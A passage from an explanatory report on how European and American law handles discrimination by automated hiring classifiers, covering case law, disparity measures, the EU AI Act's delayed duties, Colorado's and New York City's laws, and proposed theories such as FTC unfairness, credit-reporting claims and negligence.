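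A second claim, which the UK Supreme Court decided together with Essop, shows how easily a claimant can lose at this stage. Mr Naeem, a Muslim prison chaplain, challenged a pay scale that rewarded long service. The prison service had employed Muslim chaplains on salaries only since 2002, and in 2011 they earned £31,847 on average, compared with £33,811 for Christian chaplains. The court agreed that the employer had to justify this disadvantage. The prison service was already shortening the scale, and an employment tribunal had accepted the slow transition as proportionate. An appeal tribunal suggested quicker fixes, such as backdating Mr Naeem's service or giving him an extra pay step. Lady Hale wrote that a tribunal must consider alternatives that are obvious or that someone suggests. But the first tribunal had not fully explored the quicker fixes, and it was too late to do so on appeal,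 so Mr Naeem lost. A claimant challenging a classifier would likewise have to propose alternative models early, probably before seeing the company's data.

The data needed to show group disadvantage may not exist. EU data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation as special categories of personal data, which organisations generally may not process without a specific legal ground. Disparities by sex and age are easier to measure because neither is on the list. Claimants also have no general right to see what data an employer holds. Galina Meister, a software developer born in Russia, applied twice for a job with a German company and was not interviewed either time. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, or on what basis, although a court could count the company's refusal to disclose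 anything against it.

Few discrimination claims about classifiers have reached a judgment. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier in Britain, alleged that Uber Eats removed him from its app after face-recognition checks repeatedly failed to recognise him. The company settled in 2024, so no tribunal decided whether the software was indirectly discriminatory. As in the United States, most rejected applicants never learn enough to start a case, and letting an association sue in their place helps only if the association can find out more than they can.

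### Conditional demographic disparity

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that much of this vagueness is deliberate. European judges decide case by case which groups to compare, what evidence counts and how large a gap is too large. Wachter and her colleagues call this contextual equality and want to preserve it because the right answer depends on social circumstances. But a developer cannot turn such judgements into code, so the three researchers propose that companies calculate one standard statistic and let judges interpret it.

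Their measure, conditional demographic disparity, compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people who pass, among applicants who are alike in some relevant way. For group B and a category of applicants r, the disparity is

P(B | rejected, r) − P(B | passed, r).

A positive result means that B is over-represented among the rejected. If everyone in the screening example belongs to a single category, B supplies 800 of the 1,500 people rejected (53.3%) and 200 of the 500 who pass (40%), a disparity of 13.3 percentage points. Now suppose the company was filling two kinds of job:

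| | First job | Second job |
|---|---|---|
| Members of A who pass | 250 of 500 | 50 of 500 |
| Members of B who pass | 125 of 250 | 75 of 750 |
| B's share of the rejected | 33.3% | 60% |
| B's share of those who pass | 33.3% | 60% |
| Disparity | 0 | 0 |

The totals are still 300 and 200, but the disparity within each job is zero. B does worse overall because more of its members applied for the job that is harder to get.

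The result depends on how applicants are divided into categories. Dividing them by job seems fair, but dividing them by address and schooling would hide the two-clue model's disparity, just as controlling for those inputs did in the American pattern-or-practice claim. Because no formula can determine which differences between applicants a company may legitimately take into account, somebody has to decide.

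Averaging over the categories can also hide disparities that run in opposite directions. Amazon, which built the measure into a tool for developers, weights each category by its number of people. A disparity of ten points against B in one job and ten points in B's favour in an equally large one would therefore average to zero. The American Supreme Court refused to accept this kind of offsetting in Teal.

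Thomsen raises a more basic objection in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, arguing that unequal results are bad because of the harm they cause, and that measures of parity invite levelling down. The company in the screening example could bring its disparity to zero by rejecting another 100 members of A, which would do nothing for B. This objection is strong against using the measure as a target for developers, but weaker against the use that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had in mind, where a court uses the figure only to establish that the company has something to explain.

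### The AI Act and equality bodies in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on developers before anyone brings a claim. It treats AI for recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, developers of such systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to prevent and mitigate them. They must also consider what the data are supposed to measure, and make them as free of errors as possible. These duties address two of the causes described earlier, a badly chosen target and supervisors who underrate good workers. But the Act sets no numerical limit on disparities. It refers to "discrimination prohibited under Union law", so the directives' unsettled thresholds still apply.

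None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for recruitment and credit systems now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices on August 2, 2028. The delay is partly because the technical standards that tell developers how to comply are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

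According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties apply to a recruitment system launched before December 2, 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A vendor that releases its model in November 2027 and makes no substantial changes could sell it to private employers for years without having to check its data for bias under the Act.

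The new rule on sensitive data took effect sooner. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use special categories of data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves this permission to a new Article 4a and extends it to employers and others who use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities had advised in January that such processing should remain limited to what is strictly necessary. The final text keeps that standard. A company must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period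 ends.

Article 4a removes a good excuse for not measuring disparities, but it does not require those it newly covers to measure them. It may also do little for claimants, because the safeguards that protect their privacy can remove evidence they might need. A company that follows the rules could test its classifier by ethnicity, correct any disparities it finds and delete the records before a rejected applicant has found a lawyer.

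Public bodies could fill part of that gap. Two EU directives adopted in May 2024 set minimum standards for equality bodies, the national institutions that promote equal treatment and help victims, like the one that sued Feryn. Governments had until June 19, 2026 to put the directives into national law. Equality bodies must be independent, have enough money and staff, and be able to investigate suspected discrimination. They must also be able to act in court, but each country may choose whether they do so by suing on behalf of victims, joining a case to support them, or suing in their own name in the public interest. Only a suit in the body's own name avoids the need for an identified victim, and a government can comply with both directives without allowing such suits.

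## Duties, audits and outcome reports imposed before anyone complains

An equality body that can sue in its own name still has to find out that something is wrong. Several American states and New York City have tried to address this by requiring companies to check or explain their classifiers before anyone complains. Such a law would reveal the disparity in the screening example only if somebody has to compare group A's 30% with group B's 20%, and if someone who can act on the comparison sees it.

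### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado went furthest with *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The definition covered any unlawful difference in treatment or impact that disfavoured "an individual or group of individuals" because of a protected characteristic. The act applied to systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education, insurance, health care, and legal and government services.

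An employer using such a system had to assess it at least once a year, and again within 90 days of a substantial change. The assessment had to analyse the known or foreseeable risks of discrimination, describe what the employer had done about them, and list any performance measures the employer had used. The employer also had to check every year that the system was not discriminating. According to the legislature's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an employer that discovered discrimination had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general, who alone could enforce the act. An employer that followed these steps would be presumed to have used reasonable care.

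The company in the screening example would probably have noticed its impact ratio of 0.67, since it is hard to review a classifier for discrimination without comparing selection rates. But the act did not require that comparison or any other particular statistic, and an employer did not have to include information beyond what it reasonably had. An employer that had never recorded its applicants' race could have left selection rates out of its assessment.

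An employer that did find the gap might still have reported nothing, because the definition covered only unlawful impact. If the employer believed that business necessity justified its classifier, it could conclude that the disparity was not discrimination. The act gave applicants no right to read the assessment. The employer had to publish only a website summary of the systems and data it used and how it managed the risks.

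### The act that replaced it

Colorado's 2024 act never took effect. The legislature postponed it and then, while xAI's constitutional challenge was pending, replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care to protect individuals and groups | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
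| Assessing the system | Every year and after substantial changes | Not required |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering it | Not required |
| Notice that a system is in use | Before the decision | Before the decision |
| Explanation after a rejection | Main reasons, the system's role, and the type and source of the data | Within 30 days: the decision, the system's role, and how to get details of the system and data |
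| Correcting personal data | Yes | Yes, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | If technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

Colorado's earlier act already gave individuals rights to reasons, correction and appeal. In 2026 the legislature kept these rights in altered form but removed the provisions that would have made companies examine their results for whole groups. EPIC, a privacy organisation, opposed the change. Its *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) lists the duty of care, risk management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general among the provisions removed.

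The new act does help people who sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law. A vendor can be liable along with the employer if the employer used the product as the vendor intended, and courts must divide responsibility according to fault. Neither company can use an indemnity clause to pass its share to the other, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). An applicant with a claim under Colorado law would therefore have a firmer basis for suing a vendor than Derek Mobley's agency argument against Workday.

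### What a rejected applicant could learn about her group

The attorney general must adopt rules on the explanation by January 1, 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft issued in August and revised in October, would require an employer to give its main reasons specifically, and a reference to "internal standards" would not be enough. If the employer relied on a score, it would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. If it relied on an inference, such as one about the applicant's social class, it would have to identify the inference and the facts behind it. An employer that could not explain how its system influenced the decision would be breaking the law, which is close to the standard that Grimmelmann and Westreich's fictional court imposed. However, an employer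 could withhold trade secrets if it told the applicant it was doing so.

Suppose the company uses the earlier model based on address and schooling, with a threshold of 22%. A rejected member of B would learn that an automated system had scored her at 21%, below the threshold, because of where she lived and which schools she attended. She would learn far less from an ordinary rejection email. A lawyer who knew the city would recognise both inputs as possible proxies for race.

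But 40 members of A would get the same explanation, and she could not learn from it that 640 members of B had also received it. The August draft allowed but did not require employers to add statistics on how often the system produced each result. Here, those statistics would show that 34% of applicants received a result of 21%, 32% received 25% and 34% received 29%. The figures would be the same if A and B changed places.

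Applicants could not work out the disparity by pooling their letters either, because only people with an adverse outcome get one. In the screening example, an advocacy group that collected all 1,500 letters would find that 53% had gone to members of B. But it would not know whether B made up 50% of the applicants, in which case there is a disparity, or 53%, in which case there is none.

The 2026 act supplies some of the information that Kim and Eisler say claimants lack. The applicant learns that an algorithm was involved and, if she asks, the name of the system and its vendor, well before the federal deadline for filing a charge. But she does not get the results for each group.

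The right to human review could help some of the people the classifier wrongly rejected. Suppose supervisors had underrated B's good workers, so that 100 of its 800 rejected members would do the job well, and suppose reviewers can recognise all of them. If every rejected applicant asked for a review, the gap would disappear. If only a tenth asked, about ten more members of B would pass, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.67 to 0.70. The company might also argue that reviewing hundreds of rejections for one job is not commercially reasonable. The right to correct data would help even less, because an applicant can correct a wrong address but can't change how the model scores an accurate one.

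An employer could therefore comply fully with the act, sending every letter on time and reviewing every case it was asked to, while passing members of B at about two thirds of A's rate. If it failed to send the letters, the attorney general would usually have to give it 60 days to fix the violation before suing, unless it was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the act's first fiscal year, only half of which falls after January 1, assuming the department would need two fifths of one extra employee.

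### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to measure group outcomes. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an employer that uses an automated tool in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. Employers that do not comply face civil penalties.

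Under the city's rules, the auditor calculates a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest to get an impact ratio. In the screening example, the published ratio would be 0.67. The audit does not cover age or disability, so it could not reveal the age disparity that the claimants allege against Workday.

When a tool produces a score and leaves the threshold to the employer, as many do, the auditor counts everyone who scored above the median as selected. The resulting ratio can be very different from the one produced by the employer's actual decisions. Suppose scores in groups A and B follow bell curves with the same spread, and B's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 55% of A and 45% of B will score above the overall median, giving a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the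 top 5% of applicants, it will interview about 6.3% of A and 3.7% of B, a ratio of about 0.6. The published ratio would pass the four-fifths rule even though the employer's actual ratio was well below 0.8.

Local Law 144 penalizes employers for failing to audit, publish or give notice, but not for a poor ratio, so an employer may publish 0.67 and go on using the tool. But the published figure would help anyone preparing a disparate impact claim, which gives an employer with a bad result a strong reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool. The city's rules leave room for this because they cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override conclusions reached in other ways. The classifier in the screening example is covered because it rejects people by itself, but an employer whose recruiter glances at each application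 might claim that its classifier is exempt.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found only 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. It is unclear how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer without a covered tool does not have to publish either. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but Wright and colleagues point out that the high ratios could also arise because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

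The city has not done much better at finding violations. New York's state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited its enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), his auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the department handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit. Enforcement matters most with these employers, because applicants cannot complain about a tool they don't know about.

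### California, Illinois and New Jersey

Other states have mostly applied existing discrimination law to automated decisions. In California, civil rights rules in force since October 2025 confirm that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated hiring tools. Employers must keep related records for four years, and courts may consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias, how well, and what it did about the results. The rules do not require employers to test their tools or publish anything, but a claimant who sues in time could use the records to calculate selection rates. The state's record-keeping requirement will matter more if the EEOC abolishes the federal one.

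California's privacy regulator has issued separate rules that take effect on the same day as Colorado's new act. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the rules apply only where a system makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, and only to businesses above certain sizes. These businesses must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human. A hiring tool is exempt if the employer uses it solely to assess ability to do the job and it works for that purpose "without unlawfully discriminating". The exemption gives employers a reason to test their tools, but it also leaves them to judge first whether a tool discriminates unlawfully, which is the question a disparate impact case would decide. Businesses must also assess the risks of some kinds of data processing, but Kim and Eisler note that they send the regulator only a summary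 and an executive's attestation, with no results by group.

Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois for an employer to use AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination". The law covers recruitment and hiring, requires employers to tell people that they are using AI, and forbids them to use ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. The ZIP code ban could apply to the address in the two-clue model, but it would not apply to the schools, which carry just as much information about group membership.

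New Jersey's December 2025 rules also apply ordinary disparate impact law to automated hiring tools. In all three states, a member of B who knew the selection rates in the screening example would have a promising claim, but none requires the company to calculate those rates and report them to anyone.

### Testers, outcome reports and audit rights

Kim and Eisler think that obtaining this missing information should come before any change to the definition of discrimination. They first propose testing algorithms with invented applicants. Civil rights groups have long sent testers to ask about homes they did not intend to rent. In Havens Realty v. Coleman (1982), the Supreme Court held that a Black tester could sue under the Fair Housing Act after an agent lied to her about available apartments. Kim and Eisler also cite a 2020 ruling that researchers who create fictitious profiles do not violate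 the federal computer crime statute, even if they breach a website's terms of service.

They say this would need no change to substantive law, which seems optimistic for employment. The tester in Havens could sue because the Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about whether a home is available. Title VII has no matching provision, and a fictitious applicant loses no actual job. But testers could still gather evidence for real applicants or for a state attorney general.

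Testing works best when a model responds to the characteristic itself or to a name. If testers send the two-clue model pairs of applications that differ only in the name, it will treat both applications in each pair alike, because names are not among its inputs. If they vary the address, they will learn that it affects the model's decision, but not how much this harms B. To measure the true impact ratio of 0.38, they would have to invent applicants who match the real population, in which 80% of B and 20% of A have each clue. If they gave both groups the same addresses and schools, the ratio would be 1.

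Testers also need many applications. With 145 invented applicants from each group, the ten-point gap in the screening example would reach statistical significance only about half the time. To raise that chance to 80%, testers would need about 290 from each group, and they would have to send them all to one employer without arousing suspicion. To test a vendor like pymetrics, people would also have to play its assessment games as the invented applicants.

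The second proposal is to require employers, lenders and landlords that use algorithms to report their outcomes by protected group. Kim and Eisler model this on the EEO-1 workforce report, though the new report would also have to include rejected applicants. This reform most clearly addresses the screening example, because the company would have to report how many applicants from each group passed its screen.

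If each report also named the vendor, the model version and the threshold, a regulator could combine the results of the fifty small employers described earlier. The regulator still could not identify the people whom every employer rejects, because the reports would contain only totals.

Their third proposal would let regulators demand aggregate results from the company that runs the algorithm, but not its source code or trade secrets. This would weaken the kind of privilege claim that kept Workday's bias tests from Mobley, because a company would find it much harder to call selection rates legal advice if a statute required it to give them to a regulator.

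The EEOC has proposed to abolish the EEO-1 report and has stopped investigating disparate impact, so even if Congress required outcome reports, the agency might not read them. States are better placed to try these proposals, and private claimants would benefit if the reports were public.

### Cost, gaming, privacy and quotas

Businesses object to the cost of even Colorado's narrower act. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, complains that the state has published no estimate of compliance costs and asks for at least twelve months after the final rules. In the October draft, the attorney general kept the January date but promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replies that the promise is not binding and gives businesses no guidance on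 what to prepare for.

These complaints about timing are reasonable, but cost is a much weaker argument against measuring group outcomes. In the screening example, Colorado's act requires 1,500 individual explanations, each giving the correct reasons, plus a human review for many of the people who ask. An outcome report would require only four numbers, which an employer that already records its applicants' race could produce in minutes. The employer would worry mostly about how a claimant might use them.

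Gaming is a more serious problem if the law attaches consequences to a fixed threshold. The company in the screening example could reach an impact ratio of 0.8 by passing 40 more members of B or by rejecting 50 more members of A. New York's rules also make it possible to hide a gap, because they let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. If one employer passes 30% of A and 20% of B and another does the reverse, the combined figures would hide both gaps. Regulators could prevent much of this by collecting the raw counts from each employer at each stage of hiring and setting no official pass mark. Analysts could then apply a significance test as well as the ratio, and see whether a gap had moved from the classifier to the interview.

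Outcome reports also require employers to ask people about their race and other sensitive matters. Publishing only totals protects most of those who answer. But if an employer had a single applicant from some group and reported a selection rate of zero for it, anyone who knew she had applied would know that she was rejected. The usual solution is to leave small groups out. New York lets auditors omit any category with less than 2% of the people in the data, so an auditor with data on 1,000 applicants can omit a group of 19. A confidential report to a regulator would lose less information, because the regulator could add the group's results to those from other employers.

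The hardest objection is that an employer that must report a gap will be tempted to close it by selecting people by group. Kim and Eisler answer that detection alone reduces this danger, because a regulator examines measurable outputs instead of second-guessing a manager's judgement. This is only partly convincing, because a company facing bad publicity over a ratio of 0.67 could pass 250 applicants from each group whether or not anyone had examined its model. Kim and Eisler concede that better detection may create pressure for remedies that the Constitution restricts. Under Ricci, the selection rates in an employer's report would not be enough to justify discarding its results because of the applicants' race.

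## Other legal theories proposed for harm by classifiers

An outcome report would show the disparity in the screening example, but a member of B would still have to win a case under the existing rules. Some scholars and claimants want to change those rules or avoid them by using consumer protection, credit reporting or negligence law.

### Classification bias

Pauline Kim argues that Title VII already prohibits classification bias. She relies on the clause that forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify" workers or applicants in ways that tend to deprive any individual of opportunities because of race or another listed characteristic. Kim reads this clause as a direct ban on scoring systems that worsen inequality between protected groups, though lawyers usually treat it as the source of disparate impact law.

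Kim points out that the clause doesn't mention business necessity. When Congress added that defence to Title VII in 1991, it used a new subsection and left the older wording unchanged. She also relies on a footnote in Wards Cove, a case against salmon canneries that housed and fed their mostly non-white cannery workers separately from the mostly white workers in better jobs. The Supreme Court remarked that the workers might be able to challenge the segregated dormitories under this clause without showing a disparate impact on hiring or promotion. Kim admits that the remark is ambiguous.

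A claimant would have to prove that the scoring system disadvantages her group, and could do so by running it on its training data. This would help against a small employer with too few applicants for a significance test, because the training data may contain thousands of records. If the system's results on that data showed no gap between groups, she could still use its results for real applicants.

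The employer would then have to prove that faulty or unrepresentative data had not distorted the model, and that the correlations behind it are meaningful. Kim mentions a study which found that employees who installed a new web browser instead of using the one that came with the computer stayed in their jobs longer. Some unobserved trait may explain both facts, or the link may be a coincidence, and an employer that couldn't say what its model was measuring would lose the case.

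In the screening example, the outcome would depend on why the gap exists. If supervisors had underrated B's good workers, the company could not show that its labels were sound. If B's base rate really is lower and the company can explain its inputs, it has a good chance of winning. Often nobody can tell which is true. That uncertainty tends to hurt the claimant under current law but would hurt the company under Kim's proposal.

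Kim would also give employers a defence that the Supreme Court rejected in Teal. If the recruiter offset the classifier's disparity by hiring 60 people from each group, the company would not be liable. She reasons that the harm is to the group, and that employers will avoid checking their models if they are liable for a disparity at any stage. Under this defence, the 800 rejected members of B would have a weaker claim than they have now.

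This defence also exposes the main weakness in her reading of the statute. In Teal, the Court interpreted the same clause she relies on and emphasised the words "any individual". Those words are hard to read as both creating a new claim about group disadvantage and letting an employer offset harm to some members of the group by favouring others. The 1991 subsection also allows a claimant to establish disparate impact "only if" its conditions are met, and a court could easily decide that classification bias is the same thing as disparate impact and must meet those conditions too.

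Kim doubts that private lawsuits would be enough. The usual remedy would be an order to fix or abandon the model, which gives an individual little financial reason to sue. She suggests that regulators might instead approve models before employers use them, as they do with drugs, or set standards for data and validity that would give complying employers some protection.

### Unfair practices and the Federal Trade Commission

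Selbst and Barocas (2023), in *Unfair Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already has the power it needs to address harm by classifiers. The FTC Act forbids unfair practices in commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC doesn't need a complainant, a protected group or proof of intent. It can also act against vendors, and in industries that no civil rights statute covers. The advocacy organisation Upturn (2022) had urged the FTC to make rules against discrimination for similar reasons. It added that civil rights laws do not make companies take comprehensive steps to measure and correct discrimination.

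Selbst and Barocas suggest that the Commission could proceed as it did with data security, where it developed standards largely by bringing cases against careless companies one at a time. The Commission came close to this in December 2023 with its case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. It alleged that Rite Aid had acted unfairly by failing to take reasonable measures against false matches, which were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Rite Aid settled and agreed not to use the technology for five years, so no court ruled on the theory.

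The unfairness test suits the screening example well if supervisors underrated B's good workers. A hundred capable people lose a total of $800,000 in wages, and the company gains nothing by rejecting them. The Commission would not have to identify them. Applicants could not avoid the injury because they didn't know how the model worked. However, the Commission might first have to persuade a court that job applicants count as consumers.

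The test is much less useful if the recruiter has time for only 500 people. 1,500 applicants fail whether the company passes 300 from A and 200 from B or 250 from each. If the two sets of 500 would do the job equally well, the total injury is the same, and a standard that ignores protected groups provides no reason to prefer the equal split. To object to the company's model, the Commission would have to treat the unequal split as an injury in itself, and would then be enforcing discrimination law under a different statute.

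In 2023, a federal judge in Texas rejected a similar step by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose statute defines unfairness in much the same way. The Bureau had told its examiners to treat discrimination as an unfair practice. The judge held that such an important extension needed clearer authority from Congress, which had dealt with discrimination in separate statutes. Selbst and Barocas discuss this kind of objection and think the Commission has the authority despite it. In LabMD v. FTC (2018), a data security case, an appeals court refused to enforce an order requiring a laboratory to run a "reasonable" security programme, because the order did not specify what the laboratory had to do. An order to test a model "reasonably" for bias could fail for the same reason.

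The Federal Trade Commission does not currently pursue disparate impact claims, so it could bring another case like Rite Aid, which was about careless mistakes, but not one about a gap in selection rates. Private individuals cannot sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act, so they cannot take the Commission's place in federal court. States can use their own consumer protection laws, as Massachusetts did against the student lender Earnest.

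The proposal may most benefit people outside every protected group. The Commission could ask a vendor why ten different employers rejected the same applicants, a question Title VII doesn't require any individual employer to answer. The Commission would still need evidence that those rejections were mistakes.

### Applicant scores as consumer reports

In January 2026, two Californian job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold under a law older than any of these systems. Eightfold's software gives applicants a "Match Score" from 0 to 5. The applicants' lawyers include Jenny Yang, the former EEOC chair. Kistler has worked in product and project management for about 19 years. In December 2025, she applied for two product manager jobs at PayPal through web pages with Eightfold's name in the address, and did not get an interview for either.

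Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) relies on a statute that Congress passed in 1970 to control companies that compiled files on people for lenders, insurers and employers. The Act defines a consumer report as a communication about, among other things, a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living", for use in deciding whether that person gets credit, insurance or a job. The claimants have to prove that the Match Score is such a report and that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, which is a company that regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. They do not have to prove that the score was biased or wrong, or that it cost them a job.

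If they are right, an employer must tell applicants in a separate document that it will obtain a report, and must get their permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer must give her a copy and a chance to dispute it. The agency must investigate and correct errors. Damages under the federal Act run from $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, and a matching California statute allows $10,000.

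Whether the Act applies depends largely on where the data come from. Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold adds information from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub to what applicants submit, and infers their attitudes and aptitudes. Eightfold denies this. It argues that it is a software company that neither compiles files from outside sources nor sells reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised in 2024 that the Act could cover hiring scores if their developer used data from sources other than the employer receiving the scores, but withdrew that advice in 2025. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard Eightfold's motion to dismiss on August 4 and had not ruled as of September, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026).

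The Act would not apply to the screening example if the company had built the classifier itself and used only its own applicants' data, because no outside agency would supply a report. It would more plausibly apply to Pymetrics, which reused applicants' game results for other employers.

Suppose a vendor supplied the scores and the Act covers them. A rejected member of B could learn that the vendor had left out one of her qualifications, and have it added. If the vendor corrected such errors for 20 rejected people in each group, and all of them then passed, the classifier would pass 320 from A and 220 from B. The gap would still be ten points, and the impact ratio would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69. Like Colorado's right of correction, the Act would not help someone whose low score came from accurate facts.

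She might not get the whole explanation, because the Act does not require an agency to disclose risk scores and similar predictions when people ask for their files. An employer would still have to give her a copy of any report before rejecting her because of it. Neither the file nor the report would contain the selection rates.

Damages would not depend on the disparity either. If the vendor wilfully violated the Act once for each of the 2,000 applicants, it would owe between $200,000 and $2 million, half of it to members of A. The Act addresses discrimination directly only by requiring an employer to certify that it will not use a report in violation of equal opportunity law, so Title VII still governs the question of group disparity.

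The usual objection to the Eightfold lawsuit is that it stretches an old statute. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that legislators, not courts, should decide what developers of such systems owe applicants. This objection is not very persuasive if the claimants can prove their allegations, because a company that gathers outside information about applicants and sells assessments of them is doing roughly what worried Congress in 1970. It is much more persuasive if Eightfold only analyses what applicants and employers provide.

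### Negligence

In a negligence claim, a rejected applicant would argue that the company failed to take reasonable care, for example by not testing its classifier. Such a claim is unlikely to succeed under ordinary negligence law, because American courts seldom award damages for carelessness that costs a stranger only money. Scholars have therefore looked for a duty of care within discrimination law. David Oppenheimer argued in *Negligent Discrimination* (1993) that an employer should be liable under Title VII if it fails to take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination that it knows about or should expect. Courts already apply a similar rule when an employer should have known that one worker was harassing another.

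The wording of Title VII leaves some room for Oppenheimer's theory of a duty of care. As Kim notes, its ban on refusing to hire someone because of race does not mention intent or motive, and the meaning depends on the words "because of". But the Supreme Court treats that provision as a ban on intentional discrimination, so the Court would have to change its reading, or a new statute would have to create the duty. Colorado's abandoned 2024 act would have done so.

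Judges often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose that testing the classifier properly costs $20,000, and that there is a one-in-ten chance that the test would reveal and lead the company to fix a flaw that would otherwise cost members of B $800,000 in wages. The expected benefit is $80,000, so a company that skips the test is careless.

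The fifty small employers that share a vendor's model would each wrongly reject about two members of B, at a cost of $16,000, so the expected benefit of testing is only $1,600 for each employer. None of them would be careless for skipping a $20,000 test, but the vendor would be, since its model causes the whole $800,000 loss. Negligence would put the duty on the business best able to discover the problem, which Title VII does only if a court accepts a theory like Mobley's.

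It would also give companies less reason to stay ignorant of a disparity, because the failure to test would itself be evidence against them.

The rule would excuse some disparities that current law does not. If the company tests its classifier, finds the impact ratio of 0.67, and searches sensibly for a better model without finding one, it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing. In a disparate impact case, it would still have to prove business necessity, and could lose if it refused to adopt a better model that the claimant's expert had found. A company that never tested an accurate classifier would be careless, but it might also owe nothing, because testing would not have changed the outcome.

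Causation is the greatest difficulty for individual claimants. A member of B would have to show that she would probably have passed if the company had tested its model, but the chance that she would have passed is one in eight. Some American courts compensate patients for a lost chance of recovery after medical negligence, but they have been reluctant to do so in other kinds of case. A regulator that could penalise companies for failing to test would avoid this problem, much as Ed Bridges did in his case against South Wales Police.

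Companies could also satisfy a weak version of the duty without achieving much. Courts often look at common practice to decide what care is reasonable. A court might accept a lender's drop-one analysis, despite its weaknesses, because it was so common among the lenders Black and colleagues studied.

### The case against extending liability

Gail Heriot, a law professor and former member of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights, thinks the law already reaches too far. Her article *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* (2020), which the Office of Legal Counsel used in its opinion on Title VII, argues that nearly every hiring criterion excludes more people from some racial, ethnic, religious or sex group than from another. Groups differ in education, experience and interests, so this happens whether an employer asks for a degree, a clean driving record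 or a second language. If challenged, an employer then has to justify almost anything it does, and enforcement agencies can choose whom to pursue. Heriot argues that Congress meant in 1964 to stop employers from treating individuals differently because of race or sex, and otherwise to leave them free to set their own qualifications.

The argument becomes stronger as employers collect more data. In the earlier example with 100,000 applicants from each group, a gap of half a percentage point was statistically significant, and few criteria produce a smaller gap between two large groups.

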